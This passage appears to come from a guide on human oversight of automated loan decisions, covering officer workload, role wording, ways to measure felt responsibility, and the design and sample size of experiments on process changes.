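Kupfer and colleagues point out that automation bias often occurs when people have a heavy workload or several tasks at once, conditions that their quiet computer room did not reproduce. Neither they nor Wiles and colleagues varied the workload, so the effect of a target on felt responsibility is still a guess, although one can calculate its effect on what an officer can do.

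Suppose the system recommends refusal in 40 per cent of cases, and that a proper check takes 12 minutes for a recommended refusal, including a possible phone call, and two minutes for an approval. The average is then 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 2 = 6 minutes, so she can handle ten files an hour. If the bank keeps its target of 15 an hour, her six recommended refusals and nine approvals would take 90 minutes. She has to leave out a third of the work to meet the target, and the easiest part to leave out is the phone calls, which are her main way of adding to the system's information.

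The bank should measure how long a check takes before it sets the target, by timing officers who actually catch planted errors. Averages from the existing log would mostly show how long it takes to click. A lower target means hiring more staff or making mortgage applicants wait longer. If that is too expensive, the bank could have officers check only a random half of the recommended refusals and make the model owner answerable for the rest. This would be honest, but applicants in the unchecked half would lose a safeguard, and data-protection law may not allow it.

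### What happens to someone who overrules the system

An officer who overrules the system takes a personal risk. If she approves a loan against its recommendation and the borrower defaults, the mistake can be traced to her in the log, whereas the bank will probably never find out if she signs a mistaken refusal. Observers may also judge her more harshly for going against advice, as observers in Leib and colleagues' experiment did with people who ignored a recommendation to be generous. Very few overrides can be a warning sign once the system is in use, and one possible cause is that officers have noticed they are more likely to be blamed for overruling it than for following it.

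The experiments on labels and instructions did not vary the consequences of overruling the system, so there is no direct evidence on how protecting reviewers from penalties for overrides affects their vigilance or felt responsibility. Protection could conceivably make a reviewer feel less responsible, if she takes it to mean that nothing depends on her. The bank can reduce that risk by protecting an override only if she recorded a sound reason for it, regardless of what happens to the loan.

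The officer also needs equal treatment whether she agrees with the system or overrides it. If reviewers look only at overrides, she is interviewed about every one but never about her agreements. Reviewing equal numbers of overrides and agreements would remove much of this difference, but each override would still be more likely to be reviewed because overrides are rarer. The bank could instead review the same proportion of each, but it would then see few overrides and learn less from them. Where officers hardly ever disagree with the system, reviewing the same proportion is probably the better choice.

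### A role description for the loan officer

The wording below puts these choices together. The figures continue the example above, and the bank would have to replace them with its own.

| Part of the role | Wording |
|---|---|
| Duty | "Before you sign a recommended refusal, check that the income the system used matches the applicant's documents in amount and period. If it doesn't, or if the documents are unclear, phone the applicant. Record what you found in one sentence. You answer for this check. The head of the model team, whose name is on the screen, answers for the risk threshold and for faults that the check could not reveal." |
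| Authority | "You may hold any letter, correct the income figure and approve or refuse against the recommendation without anyone's permission. You may refer a file to a colleague once you have written down what you checked and what you are unsure about. If you report a fault in the system, the head of the model team must reply within five working days." |
| Time | "Your target is ten files an hour, which allows 12 minutes for each recommended refusal. Phone calls count as part of the work. If the queue requires a faster pace, your manager must decide in writing which checks to drop, and then answers for dropping them." |
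| Protection | "Nobody may count an override against you because the loan later went bad, if your recorded reason was sound given what you knew. Each month a reviewer draws files at random, at the same rate from your agreements and your overrides, and asks how you reached your decision. Some files in your queue contain planted errors. You will see your result on the same day, and we use it first to check whether the time and the screen are adequate." |

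The description calls the system "the system" throughout and lists what the officer should check, instead of relying on a general reminder that she is responsible. It also makes the manager's part visible. In many banks, the person who raises the target never has to say which checks will be skipped. The officer decides that alone for each file, and her name is on the result.

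## Measuring how responsible people feel

The new role description sets out what the loan officer is accountable for, but the bank still doesn't know whether she feels responsible. The bank can ask her, infer the feeling from what she does, or ask someone who watches her work. Asking her is the only direct method, but the format of the question can change her answer.

### One statement, several statements or a hundred points

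The quickest measure is a single statement, such as Faas and colleagues' "I was responsible for the crash of the drone". George and colleagues also used one statement to ask drivers about responsibility. An officer could respond to such a statement after handling a real file without losing much time. But if she misreads it or clicks the wrong number, researchers can't detect the mistake from the data.

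A scale with several statements averages out some of these errors. In an experiment with pairs of participants, Douer and Meyer averaged three statements and reported a Cronbach's alpha of .84. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of related statements, with 1 as the maximum. If the statements are equally good, it depends only on their number, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

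α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With three statements, an alpha of .84 implies an average correlation of about .64 between them, which is also the reliability of a single statement. A single statement has more random error than all three combined, which makes real differences harder to see, so an experiment using only one would need about a third more participants to detect the same effect.

A consistent scale can still measure the wrong thing. Douer and Meyer's three statements are about relying on the system, so an officer could answer them consistently without caring what happened to the applicant. Hackman and Oldham's scale and Kupfer and colleagues' statement both mix feeling responsible with other things, so each statement should contain a single idea.

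The third format is a slider or form that divides 100 points among the parties, as was used with the imagined lending teams and in Wiles and colleagues' study of managers. An officer could first rate herself, the model owner and the supplier on separate scales from 0 to 100, then divide 100 points among them in the same proportions.

| Situation | Separate ratings | Total | Divided points |
|---|---|---|---|
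| Starting point | Officer 80, model owner 60, supplier 60 | 200 | 40, 30, 30 |
| She comes to see everyone as half as responsible | Officer 40, model owner 30, supplier 30 | 100 | 40, 30, 30 |
| The bank adds the regulator to the original form | Officer 80, model owner 60, supplier 60, regulator 50 | 250 | 32, 24, 24, 20 |

In the second row, her own sense of responsibility has halved, but the divided points are unchanged. A bank that used the divided points could miss a process in which nobody feels responsible. In the third row, she loses eight points only because the form has an extra line.

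The format probably matters less when there are only two parties. *Responsibility judgments of wins and losses in the 2013 chess championship* describes earlier research finding that people's separate ratings of two actors tend to add up to 100 per cent. Ratings of three or more actors don't, unless the researcher tells people to distribute a fixed number of points. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's game, which used separate sliders, even the ratings of two parties didn't always add up to 100 per cent. Asking people to divide points suits questions where there is a fixed amount to share, such as how the bank and its supplier should split a compensation bill.

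### What people mean by "responsible"

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) tested eight notions of responsibility from philosophy and psychology, using statements that never contained the word "responsible". In two experiments with about 200 Americans each, participants read about real defendants in Florida and an imagined court that used AI in its bail decisions. The AI advised a judge in one experiment and made the decisions itself in the other. For each case, participants rated their agreement with the statements from −3 to 3.

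The table shows how much more strongly people agreed when the decision-maker was a human judge than when it was an AI program. An asterisk marks a significant difference. The last column adapts each notion to the loan desk.

| Notion | Statement about the decision-maker, shortened | Human minus AI | Version for the loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Protecting the defendant's rights is their task | 0.28* | It was my task to check the income |
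| Authority | They have the authority to do it | 0.89* | I had the authority to stop the letter |
| Power | They have the skills to do it | 0.80* | I had the skills to spot the error |
| Obligation | They should ensure that it happens | 0.21* | I should have made sure the figure was right |
| Answerability | They should justify the decision | −0.02 | I should explain this refusal |
| Cause | Their decision led to the result | 0.09 | My decision led to the refusal |
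| Blame or praise | They deserve blame, or praise, for the result | 0.03 for blame, 0.46* for praise | I deserve blame for the refusal |
| Liability | They should compensate the person harmed | −0.05 | I should help make up the loss |

Answers to the first four statements tended to correlate with each other, and so did answers about cause, blame, praise and compensation. Answerability belonged to neither group, and people agreed with it more than with any other notion, for both humans and AI.

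People rate a human judge as more responsible than an AI when asked about authority, but rate the two about the same when asked about blame. If a questionnaire just says "responsible", researchers can't tell which of these each person had in mind.

Answers also depend on what the person is said to be responsible for. Some participants read statements about protecting the defendant's rights and others about preventing further offences. In the experiment with AI decision-makers, agreement with the obligation statement was 0.99 points higher for protecting rights than for preventing offences, nearly five times the difference between human and AI. That is a large effect of wording on a seven-point scale, although Lima and colleagues call it marginal. The bank should therefore expect different answers when it asks about responsibility for "checking the income figure" and for "the refusal".

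These were judgements about other people, so officers rating themselves may not separate the notions in the same way. The bank can check by testing its survey as Lima and colleagues did. They had six people answer a draft and put the statements into their own words, then reworded some of the statements. A similar session with a few officers might show, for example, that "answer for" makes half of them think of the auditor and the other half think of the applicant.

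### Estimating very short intervals

People can shade their ratings to look conscientious or to avoid blame. Researchers who study the sense of agency have therefore looked for a measure that is harder to manipulate, and the most common is intentional binding. There are three ways to collect it:

- With the clock method, a hand rotates quickly on a screen. The participant presses a key, a tone follows about a quarter of a second later, and the participant reports where the hand was at the keypress or at the tone.
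- With interval estimation, the participant types how many milliseconds passed between the keypress and the tone.
- With interval reproduction, the participant holds down a key for as long as the interval seemed to last.

Every version needs a baseline, which in the clock method is the reported time of a keypress or tone that occurs alone. A shift from this baseline is called action binding if a keypress seems later when a tone follows it, and outcome binding if a tone seems earlier when a keypress caused it.

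Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023), in *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding*, used interval estimation. Participants pressed a key, heard a tone 150, 450 or 750 milliseconds later, and estimated the delay. The researchers told them that the delay varied and never exceeded 1,000 milliseconds, and encouraged them to use the whole range from 1 to 1,000. In a second condition, an experimenter wearing a glove pushed the participant's finger onto the key, and in a third, another tone replaced the keypress. Each condition had 66 trials, of which the first three did not count. A second experiment replaced the tones with a light bulb in virtual reality. The researchers analysed data from 43 people in each experiment.

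| What came first | Average estimate, tone | Average estimate, light |
|---|---|---|
| Participant pressed the key | 287 ms | 245 ms |
| Experimenter pressed the participant's finger down | 303 ms | 238 ms |
| An external sound or image | 336 ms | 274 ms |

The real delay averaged 450 milliseconds throughout. Participants underestimated it even between two tones they did not cause, so an underestimate alone is not evidence of binding. *The sense of agency in near and far space* criticises studies that treat it as evidence. The score is the difference from the baseline. For the tone, that difference is 336 − 287 = 49 milliseconds.

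### Whether binding reflects agency

The 49-millisecond score, which looks like an effect of acting on purpose, falls to 17 milliseconds for the tone when the baseline is the condition in which someone else pushed the participant's finger. For the light, the score against that baseline is −7 milliseconds. Participants felt the key go down and knew roughly when it would, both when they pressed it themselves and when their finger was pushed, so the two conditions differed only in whether they intended the movement. Kong and colleagues conclude that binding comes from predicting events and combining sensations, and that intention plays no part.

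Their evidence against an effect is stronger for the light than for the tone. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit with there being an effect or no effect. A value below one-third counts as substantial evidence against an effect. The Bayes factor was 0.15 for the light but 0.82 for the tone, which is inconclusive. When they left out 12 people affected by a technical fault, the value for the tone fell to 0.22. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, another virtual-reality study, found the same amount of binding with and without an intentional action when the timing and position of what people perceived were the same.

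*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025) supports the opposite view. It pooled 75 published studies of action and outcome binding, found that both were stronger when the action was more voluntary, and treats binding as a reliable measure of agency. The disagreement may arise partly because the pooled studies measured shifts in the perceived time of each event, while Kong and colleagues measured whole intervals. Kong and colleagues also point out that in most earlier experiments people couldn't predict when the involuntary movement would come. In such experiments, voluntary and involuntary actions differ in predictability as well as intention, and pooling the studies doesn't remove this problem.

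A bank also needs to know whether binding measures how responsible people feel. In *Feelings of responsibility and temporal binding*, Dewey (2024) had people either estimate intervals or rate how responsible they felt for a tone. Being involved and having a choice changed the ratings more than the estimates, and the two measures followed different patterns. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, Dewey and Knoblich (2014) found no significant correlation between binding and agency ratings among 78 people. However, every keypress in that experiment produced a tone, so people may have had little reason to give different ratings.

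Implicit and explicit measures of agency can move in opposite directions when people work with an artificial partner. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026), participants had to stop a growing circle before it turned red and they lost points. They did this alone or with "Bobby", a program that sometimes intervened. After each trial, they reproduced an interval by holding down the space bar and rated their control on a slider from 1 to 100. The implicit measure, binding, was scored as the reproduced interval divided by the real one, so a lower score means stronger binding.

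| Measure | Alone | With Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Control rating, experiment 1 | 68.7 | 63.5 |
| Control rating, experiment 2 | 71.6 | 62.0 |
| Binding score, experiment 1 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Binding score, experiment 2 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

People felt less in control with Bobby, but their binding suggested more agency. The evidence for the change in binding is fairly weak, with a Bayes factor of about 3 across both experiments. Still, a bank that relied on binding might report that its new system had strengthened its officers' agency when the officers felt less in control. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency in embodied joint action*, people who reported more agency showed stronger binding when their partner was human but not when it was a computer, which is another reason for caution.

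Binding can't assess an individual officer either. The conference paper *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* examined each person's results in two datasets. Action or outcome binding was opposite to the expected direction in 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in the other. The method also needs dozens of trials with very short delays, so the bank can leave it out.

### Asking who made the decision

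Binding and most agency ratings concern what happens after someone acts. Kong, who led the experiments with the gloved experimenter, has since argued that this misses the point at which AI now has most influence. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, proposes measuring agency at three levels:

- the decision ("I chose this option")
- the action ("I initiated my head movement")
- the outcome ("I made the light turn on").

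An officer who signs an automated refusal may know that she moved the mouse and caused the letter to go out, yet still feel that the decision came from the system. Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower people's ratings of agency over the decision but leave measures of the outcome unchanged. Researchers could test this by comparing choices people make unaided with choices they adopt after a strong AI suggestion.

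Nobody has run this test yet, and the proposal doesn't include a finished questionnaire. Its definition also combines two experiences that automation can easily separate: coming up with a decision and committing to it. An officer may study a recommendation she would never have thought of and then stand behind it completely. The bank should therefore ask about each experience separately, for instance with the statements "I reached this decision myself" and "I stand by this decision".

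### What people do

An action can have causes other than feeling responsible, even though actions may seem more trustworthy than answers because they take effort or cost money.

The bank can use its logs to measure checking effort by the number of documents an officer opens and the time she spends on them. There is reason to expect a link between this effort and her sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reports that people pay more attention to events they control, and that brain activity associated with monitoring errors weakens when their sense of agency falls. But an officer may also check carefully because she distrusts the system or expects an audit. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, neither the reminder nor the warning clearly raised both felt responsibility and checking. People can also look without being ready to act. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*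 describes drivers who failed to prevent a crash even though a supervision system had successfully reminded them to hold the wheel and watch the road.

How often people overrule a system is easy to count but is an ambiguous measure of how responsible they feel. In Le and colleagues' first experiment, people stopped the circle in about 82 per cent of trials when alone and 68 per cent with Bobby. Control ratings were also lower with Bobby, but how often a person acted did not predict how much control that person reported. An officer may overrule the system out of concern for the applicant, overconfidence or dislike of the software.

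Apologies depend heavily on manners and instructions. One officer may apologize to every refused applicant out of politeness, while another may feel terrible but say nothing because the bank's lawyers have warned staff not to admit fault.

Letting participants give up part of their bonus to compensate someone their decision had harmed seems like a stricter test, but the amount would also depend on how generous they were and how much they needed the money. People may also think that someone else should pay. Lima and colleagues found that compensation was among the notions of responsibility their participants endorsed least, for both humans and AI. They suggest that people may expect the court or the government to pay, or may not expect compensation at all, since at least 21 American states pay nothing for years of wrongful imprisonment.

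Willingness to sign can indicate either a strong or a weak sense of responsibility. An officer who feels that nothing depends on her may sign at once, while one who feels very responsible may refuse until she has phoned the applicant. Requests for a second reviewer are ambiguous in the same way. Where every letter needs a signature, signing is no evidence of how responsible the officer feels.

The bank should still record when officers check or overrule automated decisions, because these actions protect applicants. But if it used these records to measure how responsible officers feel, it could not identify an officer who feels responsible and checks nothing.

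### Asking someone who watched

Managers' opinions are easier to collect than officers' honest answers, but Douer and Meyer's experiment with pairs shows that the bank would lose information by substituting one for the other. Thirty pairs of engineering students at Tel Aviv University worked on the factory inspection task. One student in each pair made the decisions. The other sat behind and to the right, and could see every item, alert, decision and result. Each pair completed 100 trials with a weak system and 100 with an accurate one. The student making the decisions had a sensitivity of 1 throughout, the same as the weak system. After using each system, the two students filled in the same questionnaire in different parts of the laboratory.

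| | Weak system | Accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share | 69% | 12% |
| Measured share | 81% | 49% |
| Contribution as rated by the person deciding (1–7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Contribution as rated by the observer (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Observers reacted less strongly to the system than the people deciding did. With the accurate system, the ratings of the people deciding fell by 2.0 points, while observers' ratings fell by only 1.1. Across both systems, the difference between the two roles was not significant. A bank that relied on observers to evaluate a new system would see about half of the change that its officers report. It couldn't correct for this by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because observers gave lower ratings than the people deciding with one system and higher ratings with the other.

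Observers' ratings also depended more on which system they had seen first. Those who watched the weak system first rated its ability to detect defects at 5.0, and those who had already watched the accurate one rated it at 3.6. The people making the decisions rated it at 3.7 and 3.6, respectively. A manager who has seen only one system can't make this comparison.

Douer and Meyer suggest that observers such as managers may hold users responsible for bad outcomes when the users were right to trust the system. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because its statements didn't mention bad outcomes or blame. Its observers had also watched all 200 decisions at close range. Douer and Meyer suspect that managers who see only the complaints might misjudge an officer's contribution more, but the experiment didn't include such managers.

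Observers' ratings are still useful for measuring attributed responsibility. If the officer's manager blames her for refusals she doesn't feel responsible for, the bank needs to know both views, and averaging them would hide the disagreement.

### A minimum set of measures

The bank can measure the essentials with eight short statements and two figures from its records. The officer rates each statement from 1 to 7, thinking of one particular refusal. No one has validated the proposed wording, so a few officers should first explain in their own words what each statement means.

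| Measure | Wording or method | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility | Average of "This refusal is mine to answer for", "I feel personally responsible for this refusal" and, scored in reverse, "This refusal feels like someone else's responsibility" | Asks about the feeling itself, and three statements reduce random error |
| Control, knowledge and origin of the decision | "I could have changed this decision", "I knew enough to judge this application" and "I reached this decision myself", each reported separately | Helps to explain a high or low feeling, and an average would hide which element is missing |
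| Responsibility of others | "The head of the model team is responsible for this refusal" and "The system is responsible for this refusal", on separate scales | Shows whether she sees others as more responsible without forcing her own rating down |
| Checking | Share of planted errors she catches | Shows whether applicants are any safer, which the feeling alone can't |
| Causal responsibility | Her share of the outcomes, calculated from the log as in Douer and Meyer's model | Gives the bank something to compare the feeling with, so that it can look for a mismatch |

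The officer should answer soon after she signs, before anyone knows whether the refusal was a mistake, because a bad result could change how she remembers the decision. One file in 20 is enough to begin with. At ten files an hour, she would get a form about every two hours, and each would probably take her no more than a minute. The answers should go to someone other than her manager, because she has good reason to circle the seven if she thinks a low score could count against her.

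## Designing an experiment on a process parameter

Now that the bank can measure how responsible its officers feel, it can test whether changing the process affects that feeling. Suppose it wants to know whether an officer feels more responsible if she records her own judgement before she sees the system's recommendation. The studies described so far did not compare this order with the reverse, so the bank has to run its own experiment.

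### Imagined cases, simulated files and real loans

| Kind of experiment | What participants do | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined scenario | Read about a decision and rate someone's responsibility | Cheap, and can cover harm that nobody would stage | Shows what people expect to feel or think they ought to feel |
| Simulated task | Decide on invented files | The bank controls every file and recommendation | Nobody loses a house |
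| Task with real stakes | Make decisions that change what they or others are paid | Someone really gains or loses | The sums are small, and greed or generosity may affect the ratings |
| Workplace trial | Handle real applications | Real duties, habits and colleagues | Few officers, slow results, and applicants bear the cost of a bad design |

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 trials of people making decisions with an algorithm's help and found that 75 per cent used artificial settings.

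An experiment can give participants real stakes without using bank loans. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first gave members of the public a small loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and let them repay as much or as little as they liked. Banking professionals then saw these borrowers in pairs and chose one from each pair, and their pay depended on what one of their chosen borrowers had repaid. Because every borrower had already decided how much to repay, the researchers also knew what the rejected borrowers would have repaid, which a real bank would not know.

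Workplace trials are rarer, but they can be rigorous. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analysed a trial that randomized, for each case, whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendations. Seeing the recommendations did not change how often the judge was wrong.

A simulated task is the best place to start on the question about order. With a scenario, the bank would learn only what people imagine, and a workplace trial would expose applicants to an untested process. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) offers a ready-made task. Participants judged loan applications from a public dataset, each with eleven features such as income and loan amount. They decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds.

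### When the questions repeat the scenario

A recent study of legal decisions illustrates a further problem with scenario experiments. In Liu and Li (2026), *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 adults each read one of three versions of a scenario in which a decision turned out badly because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. They then rated the human reviewer and the AI from 1 to 7.

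| | Low AI involvement | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Found and organised documents | Recommended a decision, with reasons | Did most of the analysis |
| What the reviewer did | Assessed the evidence independently | Could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation | Mainly checked for obvious procedural errors, then confirmed |
| Reviewer's control | 5.07 | 3.94 | 3.32 |
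| Reviewer's responsibility | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| AI's responsibility | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |

The apparent finding that AI involvement reduces a person's control and, with it, their responsibility may reflect what participants had just read. The control questions were about whether the reviewer could inspect, correct or override the decision, which the text had already stated. Someone with no opinion about responsibility could have given the same control ratings from memory. The responsibility questions also overlapped with the text, since one was about responsibility for confirming the recommendation.

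The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. Ratings of the reviewer's responsibility differed by about 1.9 standard deviations between the low and high versions, which is very large for a few changed sentences. Liu and Li acknowledge that the control ratings may partly reflect how well people understood the text. They also note that the AI's work, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene all changed together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Participants judged a fictional reviewer, so the ratings measure attributed responsibility.

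Stating who decides does not solve this. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a plan for an experiment on AI in facial surgery, ends each scenario by stating who settles the surgical plan and how. This helps readers separate what the AI does from how much the surgeon decides, but any later question about who was in control would again test their memory.

In a simulated task, the bank can avoid this circularity by giving people a working "approve" button without describing how much control it gives them, so that they discover their authority themselves. If the bank has to use a scenario, it should vary the AI's work and the reviewer's authority separately, including the unusual case where the AI does nearly everything but the reviewer can still reject the result. It should then use questions about the reviewer's stated powers only to check that participants read the scenario correctly.

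Liu and Li kept 300 of 318 candidate records but cannot say whether the other 18 people had already read a scenario. If more people drop out of one version than another, the groups are no longer comparable. The bank's software should log everyone from the moment it assigns them to a group and record the reason for any exclusion.

### The same people or different people

An experiment can give each participant one version of the process (a between-participants design) or every version (a within-participants design). *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025) used a within-participants design with only 43 students, who inflated a virtual balloon under different degrees of automation and rated their sense of agency as they went.

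Within-participants experiments need fewer people because they cancel out lasting differences between individuals. To detect a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, the bank would need about 260 people if each person used one version of the process. If each used both, and a person's two ratings correlated at .5, it would need fewer than 70. But habits from the first version can carry over to the second, and people may notice what has changed. An officer who sees the system called a "tool" in the morning and an "employee" in the afternoon can easily guess what the study is testing, so labels need separate groups. Time limits are easier to vary within one person, provided half the participants start with each limit.

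Another option is to randomise files, so that the same officer sees the recommendation first on some and last on others. The bank could do this with real work, but Wang and Baiocchi show that it can misestimate the effect if people change with exposure. Suppose a recommendation makes an officer 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the system at first, and another 20 points more likely once she is used to seeing one on every file. The long-run effect is 30 points. In a trial that shows recommendations on a random half of files, she becomes only half as used to them, so the measured effect would be about 20 points. Effects on felt responsibility could be misestimated in the same way.

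For a workplace trial, Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have the system's help, some never do, some start at staggered times and some stop at staggered times. This separates the effect of first seeing the system from the effect of getting used to it, and shows how people decide once it is gone. Only 51 of the trials they reviewed checked for such changes. These changes matter for responsibility because a new routine may make an officer feel responsible for a week and then become something the officer does without thinking. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) warns that longer, repeated sessions may reveal problems that a short task misses.

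If the bank split its 40 officers into two groups, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.9 standard deviations. Having all 40 work under both conditions would lower that threshold to about 0.45.

### Lay people or loan officers

Members of the public are easy to recruit, but they don't have a career at the bank or years of experience with payslips, both of which could affect how responsible someone feels. Professionals can sometimes be recruited too. Gaudeul and colleagues recruited 1,411 people from banking and human resources through commercial panels.

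Researchers cannot randomly assign participants to a profession, as they can to a time limit, so a difference between experts and non-experts may not be due to expertise. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) recruited 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel. The tutors were 22 years old on average and the others 39, so any difference between the groups could be due to age.

The bank could first use lay people to find out which parameters have any effect, then test the most promising one on loan officers. This is cheaper than starting with officers, but the bank might drop a design that works only for people who know the job.

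### Keeping outcomes and accuracy the same

An experiment that compares how responsible people feel after something goes wrong has to make the same thing go wrong for everyone. Otherwise, a process that leads to better decisions will also produce fewer bad outcomes, and the ratings will reflect both the process and the outcome. Faas and colleagues solved this by making every option on the last drone flight end in a crash.

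However, the groups had different records by the time they reached that flight. The bank can prevent this difference by withholding all results. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants did not see what their instructions to the AI had produced until the end, which stopped them from learning along the way.

Nobody can prevent a guaranteed bad outcome, so the bank should also ask about files where careful reading would have revealed the error. It should ask about these before giving any results, and afterwards tell participants that nothing they did could have changed the last result.

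The system's accuracy must not change with the interface. Gaudeul and colleagues compared a "generic" lending model with a "fair" one that ignored gender and nationality. The fair model was also less accurate, at 84.5 per cent against 91.7, because they chose to use models trained on real data. That made the task more realistic, but any difference in how people treated the two models could have come from either fairness or accuracy.

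Scripted recommendations avoid this. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) simulated a medical system with deliberate errors, so that it was right 75 per cent of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) fixed accuracy at 66 per cent in four of its five conditions, while varying how well the AI's stated confidence matched its chance of being right. As well as equal accuracy, everyone should see the errors on the same files and in the same positions, because an early mistake can make people distrust everything that follows.

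Changing a process parameter can also change how long participants wait, which is easy to overlook. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), some participants watched the AI's reasoning appear before they could decide. Those who saw no reasoning got an "AI is thinking" animation that lasted as long as the brief version of the reasoning. Without the animation, they would have had less time to think, and the experiment would have varied both the display of reasoning and the time to think.

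### A loan-desk experiment with three parameters

The bank could test three parameters together by crossing them, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups. Each participant works in one group, and all participants decide on the same 12 files.

| Parameter | One half of participants | Other half | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Record their own judgement, then see the recommendation | See the recommendation, then record their own judgement | The recommendation stays up for five seconds, and everyone records a judgement and then a final decision |
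| Time with each file | 10 seconds | 40 seconds | The decision buttons appear only when the time is up |
| Label | "LoanCheck, an AI tool" | "LoanCheck, an AI employee" | The system's name, its history at the bank and who opens the file |

The last column matters most. If only the people who judged first had to record two answers, that extra work might be what made them feel responsible. The label needs the same care because, although it made no difference on average in Wiles and colleagues' experiment, the stories there also varied who had started the work.

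The screen should not show a clock. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) hid its countdown because a visible clock can itself create pressure. The bank should run a small pilot first, to confirm that most people can't check a payslip in 10 seconds but can in 40. The 40-second groups will spend six minutes longer on the files, so the other groups should begin with an unrelated six-minute task. Otherwise, they will be fresher when they answer the questions.

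The system is right on nine files and wrong on the fourth, eighth and twelfth, where it recommends refusing someone who could repay. On the fourth and eighth, it has mistaken two weeks' pay for a month's, and the payslip shows this. On the twelfth, the employer made a mistake on the payslip, so even a careful reader could not find the applicant's real income.

After the last file, each participant sees these three files again, with the decision they made on each, and rates the three statements on felt responsibility from the bank's set of measures. Asking after every file would remind participants that they were responsible, and the bank would no longer be testing the process it plans to use.

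Participants learn only then that the twelfth applicant lost the house she wanted to buy. Those who refused her learn that this happened because she had no loan. The few who approved her learn that her loan was too small because the software calculated it from the faulty payslip. Everyone then rates the statements again for this applicant, so that the bank can see whether a bad outcome changes the effect of the process.

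### How many people it needs

Suppose the smallest effect worth acting on is 0.35 standard deviations, written d = 0.35. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, that is about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting such an effect at the 5 per cent significance level:

People per side ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

This gives 128 people per group, which a small correction raises to about 130, or 260 in all. Testing all three parameters together takes eight groups, one for each combination of settings, and 33 people in each makes 264. Each parameter splits those same people in half, so the bank needs roughly as many people to test all three as to test one, rather than the 780 that three separate experiments would take.

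However, a parameter's average effect can hide how much its effect varies with other parameters. If judging first raised felt responsibility by 0.70 when people had 40 seconds and had no effect when they had 10, the average would still be 0.35. This dependence of one parameter's effect on another is called an interaction.

Interactions are harder to detect than main effects, as Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. A main effect compares two halves of the sample, with a standard error of 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation within groups and N is the total number of people. An interaction compares four quarters, with a standard error of 4σ/√N. Because the standard error is twice as large, the bank needs four times as many people to detect an interaction the same size as the main effect, or about 1,040. If the interaction is only half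 as large as the main effect, which Gelman considers a reasonable default, the bank needs 16 times as many people as for the main effect, or about 4,160.

The likely size of an interaction depends on its shape. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) reports sample sizes for three typical shapes, calculated by Sommet and colleagues (2023) in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* The table shows what they would mean if the word "employee" lowered felt responsibility by 0.35 among people given 10 seconds.

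| With 40 seconds, the label's effect | Effect at 10 seconds | Effect at 40 seconds | Difference | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses | −0.35 | +0.35 | 0.70 | 256 |
| Disappears | −0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 1,024 |
| Weakens | −0.35 | −0.20 | 0.15 | 5,575 |

A bank testing whether more time weakens the label's effect would need more people than most banks employ in lending. With 264 participants, it would have only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting even a difference of 0.35. If it did detect one, the estimate would probably be far too large, because only an exaggerated result would reach significance.

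Past results are a reason for caution too. Schweizer and Köppel cite an analysis of 131 attempts to repeat published experiments, in which 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. They recommend judging a significant result by the probability that it is true:

Probability = power × R / (power × R + α)

Here α is the significance level and R is the odds, before the experiment, that the effect is real. The paper calls R a probability, but the formula works only with odds. If the odds that an interaction is real are one to four, a significant result is 80 per cent likely to be true at 80 per cent power, and about 60 per cent likely at 30 per cent power. The bank should therefore report any interactions from its small experiment as ideas to test in a later one.

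### Analysing the ratings

The step from a rating of 5 to 6 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. Faas and colleagues therefore used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares ranks. That test works for four groups with one rating per person, but not for three crossed parameters and several files. An ordinal regression can handle that design, and it estimates how a parameter shifts the chance of each rating or a higher one without assuming equal steps.

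The average rating across three statements can take 19 values, so an ordinary linear model is usually good enough, with the ordinal model as a check. The check matters most if many people answer near 7. For example, if people with 40 seconds nearly all choose 7 whatever the label, while the answers of people with 10 seconds spread out, the label will seem to matter only under time pressure. But the scale may have had no room to show an effect in the 40-second group.

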